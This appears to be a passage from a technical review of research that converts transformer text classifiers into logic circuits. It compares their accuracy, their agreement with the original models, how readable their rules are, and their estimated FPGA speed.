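The proof that the errors add instead of compounding works for any chain of functions. Li and colleagues attribute this to defining each block's states by what the next block uses, but ignoring unused differences only makes the individual terms smaller. They contrast their bound with a result that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) discuss in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A program that imitates an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and more mistakes. T²ε bounds the total number of mistakes over all steps, whereas a classifier gives only one answer, and a wrong answer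 counts as one mistake however many blocks went wrong.

### Accuracy, agreement and size

The circuit results are averages over three conversions with different random seeds, except the sizes, which come from one conversion each. The bag of words is a much simpler model for comparison. It adds up a weight for every token in the tweet and ignores the order of the tokens.

| | Accuracy | Agreement with the original model | Size |
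|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 74.7% | 100% | 655.3 Mbit |
| Circuit, order selection | 66.5% | 69.5% | 47.9 Mbit |
| Circuit, rule selection | 57.4% | 59.7% | 67.7 Mbit |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% | not listed |
| BERT-base | 77.8% | 100% | 875.9 Mbit |
| Circuit, order selection | 70.0% | 71.1% | 29.6 Mbit |
| Circuit, rule selection | 63.7% | 64.2% | 69.2 Mbit |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.0% | not listed |

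With order selection, the circuits lose about eight percentage points of accuracy but are still more accurate than the bag of words, by 2.5 points for DistilGPT2 and 6.0 for BERT. The circuits that use only rules before the vote are not. For DistilGPT2, the rule-selection circuit is 6.6 points less accurate than the bag of words, which is also much easier to understand. Rule selection does not compare tokens with each other, which probably explains part of its gap with order selection.

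The bag of words is also a fairly weak baseline. Barbieri and colleagues trained a support vector machine, another traditional classifier, on short sequences of words and characters. It scored 64.7 on this task in macro-F1, which gives each emotion equal weight. Accuracy is often higher than macro-F1 when some classes are rare, so this classifier might be as accurate as the DistilGPT2 circuit, but Li and colleagues did not test a support vector machine.

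The input table accounts for almost all of each order-selection circuit's size, at 47.5 of the 47.9 Mbit for DistilGPT2 and 28.8 of the 29.6 Mbit for BERT. The remaining logic is still a lot to read. In the DistilGPT2 circuit, it has 240,439 literals, counting repeats. Only 12,006 belong to the rules that change a token's state, and most of the rest translate states into codes and codes into scores. The final vote can use 2,475 predicates. Rule selection halves the number of literals, but its circuits use more memory because Li and colleagues store the selection rules as complete tables.

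### Reading the rules for one tweet

Li and colleagues trace how the DistilGPT2 circuit with order selection classifies the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", which ends with a loudly crying face. The correct label is sadness, and the circuit gives sadness 1,909 more votes than joy. Of the 73 predicates that are true for this tweet, these three have the most influence:

| Predicate in the last block | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
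|---|---|---|
| Head 0 selects a token in state a | +127 | −57 |
| Head 0 selects at least two tokens in state b | +94 | −53 |
| Head 8 selects a token in state a | +82 | −58 |

The token in state a is the second half of the emoji, which the tokenizer splits in two. A rule in the block before put it in that state:

```
heads 8 and 11 each select a token in state c
AND head 10 selects a token in state d
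AND some head selects a token with code x
AND head 4 selects no token in state e
→ move to state a
```

Heads 8 and 11 select "cry". The state of "cry", c, also includes "miss" and pieces of "depression" and "anxiety". Head 10 selects the emoji, which is in state d. Heads 3 and 10 select "exhausted", which shares code x with "feel" and "miss". Head 4 selects nothing in state e, so the rule applies. The emoji counts towards sadness because of the words around it. A bag-of-words model can't express this combination because it gives each token the same weight in every tweet.

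This is far more specific than a list of important words, but it covers only part of the decision. The three predicates contribute 184, 147 and 140 votes to the lead over joy, a total of 471 out of 1,909. The other 70 predicates and the starting values supply the remaining three quarters. People also have to infer what each state means from its tokens, and the paper does not explain state e. Finding out why "cry" is in state c at this point would require following the rules back through the four earlier blocks.

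The example also doesn't show that the circuit needed the combination. "Exhausted", "cry" and a crying face each suggest sadness on their own, and the paper does not report how the bag of words classified this tweet.

### Three answers in ten differ

The order-selection circuits classify about 433 of the 1,421 test tweets differently from their original models for DistilGPT2 and 411 for BERT, so proving that one of these circuits has a property does not prove that its model has it.

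Agreement is also low by the standards of related work. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) converts small transformers trained on tasks such as copying and matching brackets into short programs, and counts a program as faithful only if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers even 90% too low, because one explanation in ten would be wrong and nobody would know which. Rudin adds that a model can match another's predictions almost perfectly while using different features, so, as in the previous section, two models can give the same answers without doing the same computation.

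The best evidence that the circuits learned something from the models comes from 2,000 tweets on other topics. On these, the order-selection circuits agreed with DistilGPT2 on 62.1% and with BERT on 59.1%, compared with 42.8% and 46.3% for the bags of words. On the emotion tweets, the circuits' lead was only four to six points. The input table may account for part of this difference, because it covers the models' whole vocabulary, whereas a bag of words learns nothing about words missing from its few thousand training tweets.

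It is less clear how much the rules reveal about the original blocks, because Li and colleagues retrain the remaining neural blocks after each replacement. DistilGPT2's first block goes through five rounds of retraining before the program converts it, and BERT's first block goes through eleven, so the lower circuits imitate altered blocks. Accuracy and agreement with the original model can also move in opposite directions. With one to three blocks replaced, the DistilGPT2 version was slightly more accurate than the original, at 75.2% to 75.7%, but agreed with it on only 82% to 91% of tweets.

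In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) have a language model write short Python programs that imitate individual attention heads, then substitute these programs for the heads in the original model and leave everything else unchanged. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. As a control, they also switched off the same heads. In TinyLlama, one of their three models, this did no more harm than substituting the programs, up to about a quarter of the heads. Successfully replacing such heads therefore doesn't show that a program captured anything important. Li and colleagues report no similar test, such as a circuit whose heads select tokens at random, so it remains uncertain how much the attention tables contribute.

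### Exact hardware and estimated speed

Li and colleagues describe their hardware version as bit-exact, meaning that it matches the software circuit, not the original language model. They exported the circuits with order selection as designs for an FPGA, a chip whose logic can be configured after manufacture. For all 1,421 test tweets, the exported designs gave the same token states after every block and the same emotion as the software. Simulations of the synthesised logic also matched on 71,255 checked cases for DistilGPT2 and 137,867 for BERT.

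These tests make an export error unlikely but do not rule one out for other inputs. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies transformers designed to be converted into Python programs. One program, which had to count how often each symbol occurs, got every sampled test right, but a solver found that it answered six for a sequence of seven 4s. It had counted correctly but had no label for seven, because no training example needed one. A solver could in principle also compare the two versions of the tweet circuits on every input, since both are logic.

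The speed figures for the circuits are estimates. Li and colleagues calculated the number of clock cycles and assumed a clock rate of 250 to 450 MHz, but they did not run the circuits on a chip or carry out place-and-route, the design step that fixes where each gate and wire goes. Cox and colleagues report speeds after this step, so their figures are more reliable. The times for the original models were measured on a graphics card.

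| | Circuit on an FPGA card, estimated | Original model on a graphics card, measured |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 1.06 to 1.91 microseconds | 890 microseconds |
| BERT-base | 2.63 to 4.74 microseconds | 1,680 microseconds |

On these figures the circuits are about 350 to 840 times as fast, and they would still be faster with a much slower clock. But these times exclude tokenization. On a palm-sized board, the DistilGPT2 circuit would take 5 to 9 microseconds, while splitting the tweet into tokens on the board's own processor would take one to two milliseconds. Starting from raw text, the board would take at least as long as the graphics card needs to run the model. For whole systems of similar cost, with tokenization included, Li and colleagues estimate that the DistilGPT2 circuit could process 8 to 10 times as many tweets per second.

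### Circuits that read a language model's features

A circuit can be exact if it replaces only the last step of the classification. In *GATEWATCH* (November 2026), Spanioli and David leave the language model unchanged and build small circuits that classify text from the model's internal activity. They tested 24 yes/no tasks, such as recognising spam, toxic comments or positive film reviews, with Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers and about nine billion parameters.

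The circuits get their input bits from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a layer's activity into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable topic or type of word. Spanioli and David turn each feature into three bits, which record whether it is active at the last token, at any token, and at two or more tokens. They then keep the bits whose frequency differs most between the two classes.

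One of their methods, Compile, first trains a logistic regression on these bits, which amounts to a single threshold neuron. It then scales and rounds the weights and bias to whole numbers and passes them to a chip-design program. Because the weights are fixed, the chip-design program can build them into the gates, so multiplying by five, for example, takes only a shift and an addition. The circuit gives the same answer as the rounded classifier for every combination of feature bits. For classifiers using the last token at layer 20, the circuits had 6,157 gates on average, ranging from 9 for detecting fake news to 12,383 for a reasoning task.

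The program then prunes the circuit to reach a chosen size. It tries replacing each gate with 0, 1 or either of the gate's inputs, and measures the resulting accuracy on 100 validation examples. It makes the replacements that reduce accuracy least, simplifies the circuit and repeats until the circuit is small enough or stops shrinking. One replacement can make many other gates unnecessary. In an example from the paper, setting one gate to 1 reduces a circuit from seven gates to a single OR gate.

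The table lists the average accuracy over the 24 tasks. Search, another of Spanioli and David's methods, tries short Boolean formulas instead of starting from a trained classifier.

| Gate limit | Compile, layer 20, last token | Search, layer 20, last token | Compile, all layers and tokens | Search, all layers and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.17% | not applicable | not reported | not applicable |
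| 10 | 71.37% | 75.33% | 78.17% | 80.77% |
| 5 | 70.95% | 74.02% | 78.48% | 80.49% |

With the same access to the model, cutting the compiled circuits from thousands of gates to ten lowers accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and cutting them from ten to five lowers it by another 0.4. The loss depends heavily on the task. With ten gates, accuracy falls from 97.18% to 97.13% for detecting whether a text mentions a living room, but from 78.19% to 58.64% for judging whether an excuse is morally valid.

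Spanioli and David point out that their five-gate Search circuits, at 80.49%, are more accurate than the unpruned circuits. But the Search circuits could choose features from all layers and tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that pruning is harmless. With full access, Compile did slightly better with five gates than with ten, but this difference is probably noise. Every five-gate circuit also meets the ten-gate limit, and 100 validation examples are too few to pick the better circuit reliably.

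For comparison, a classifier that can use all 16,384 features at layer 20 reaches 81.66% accuracy, and the best classifiers that read the model's raw activity average 83.84%. When Spanioli and David trained other types of classifier on the same few bits as the five-gate compiled circuits, accuracy rose by only about one point. The choice of bits therefore limits these circuits more than their logical form does. In an earlier experiment on recognising sad tweets, 95% of examples had the same values for the eight chosen bits as some example with the opposite label, and no circuit that reads only those bits can tell such examples apart. With 128 bits, almost no examples had this conflict, but only 7% of the test examples had a combination of values that appeared in training. For the other 93%, a truth table built from the training data would contain only don't-cares.

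A circuit with five gates can be read and checked completely, since it has at most six inputs and 64 truth-table rows. But a proof about it covers only the step from feature bits to answer, not the nine-billion-parameter language model and autoencoders that produce those bits from the text. The meaning of each bit is also uncertain, because the feature descriptions are machine-written and, as Spanioli and David acknowledge, sometimes vague or wrong. For example, one circuit judges with 80% accuracy whether a sentence is grammatical, but two of its three inputs are described as detecting legal terms and reports of growth or financial results. These descriptions do little to explain how the circuit recognises good grammar.
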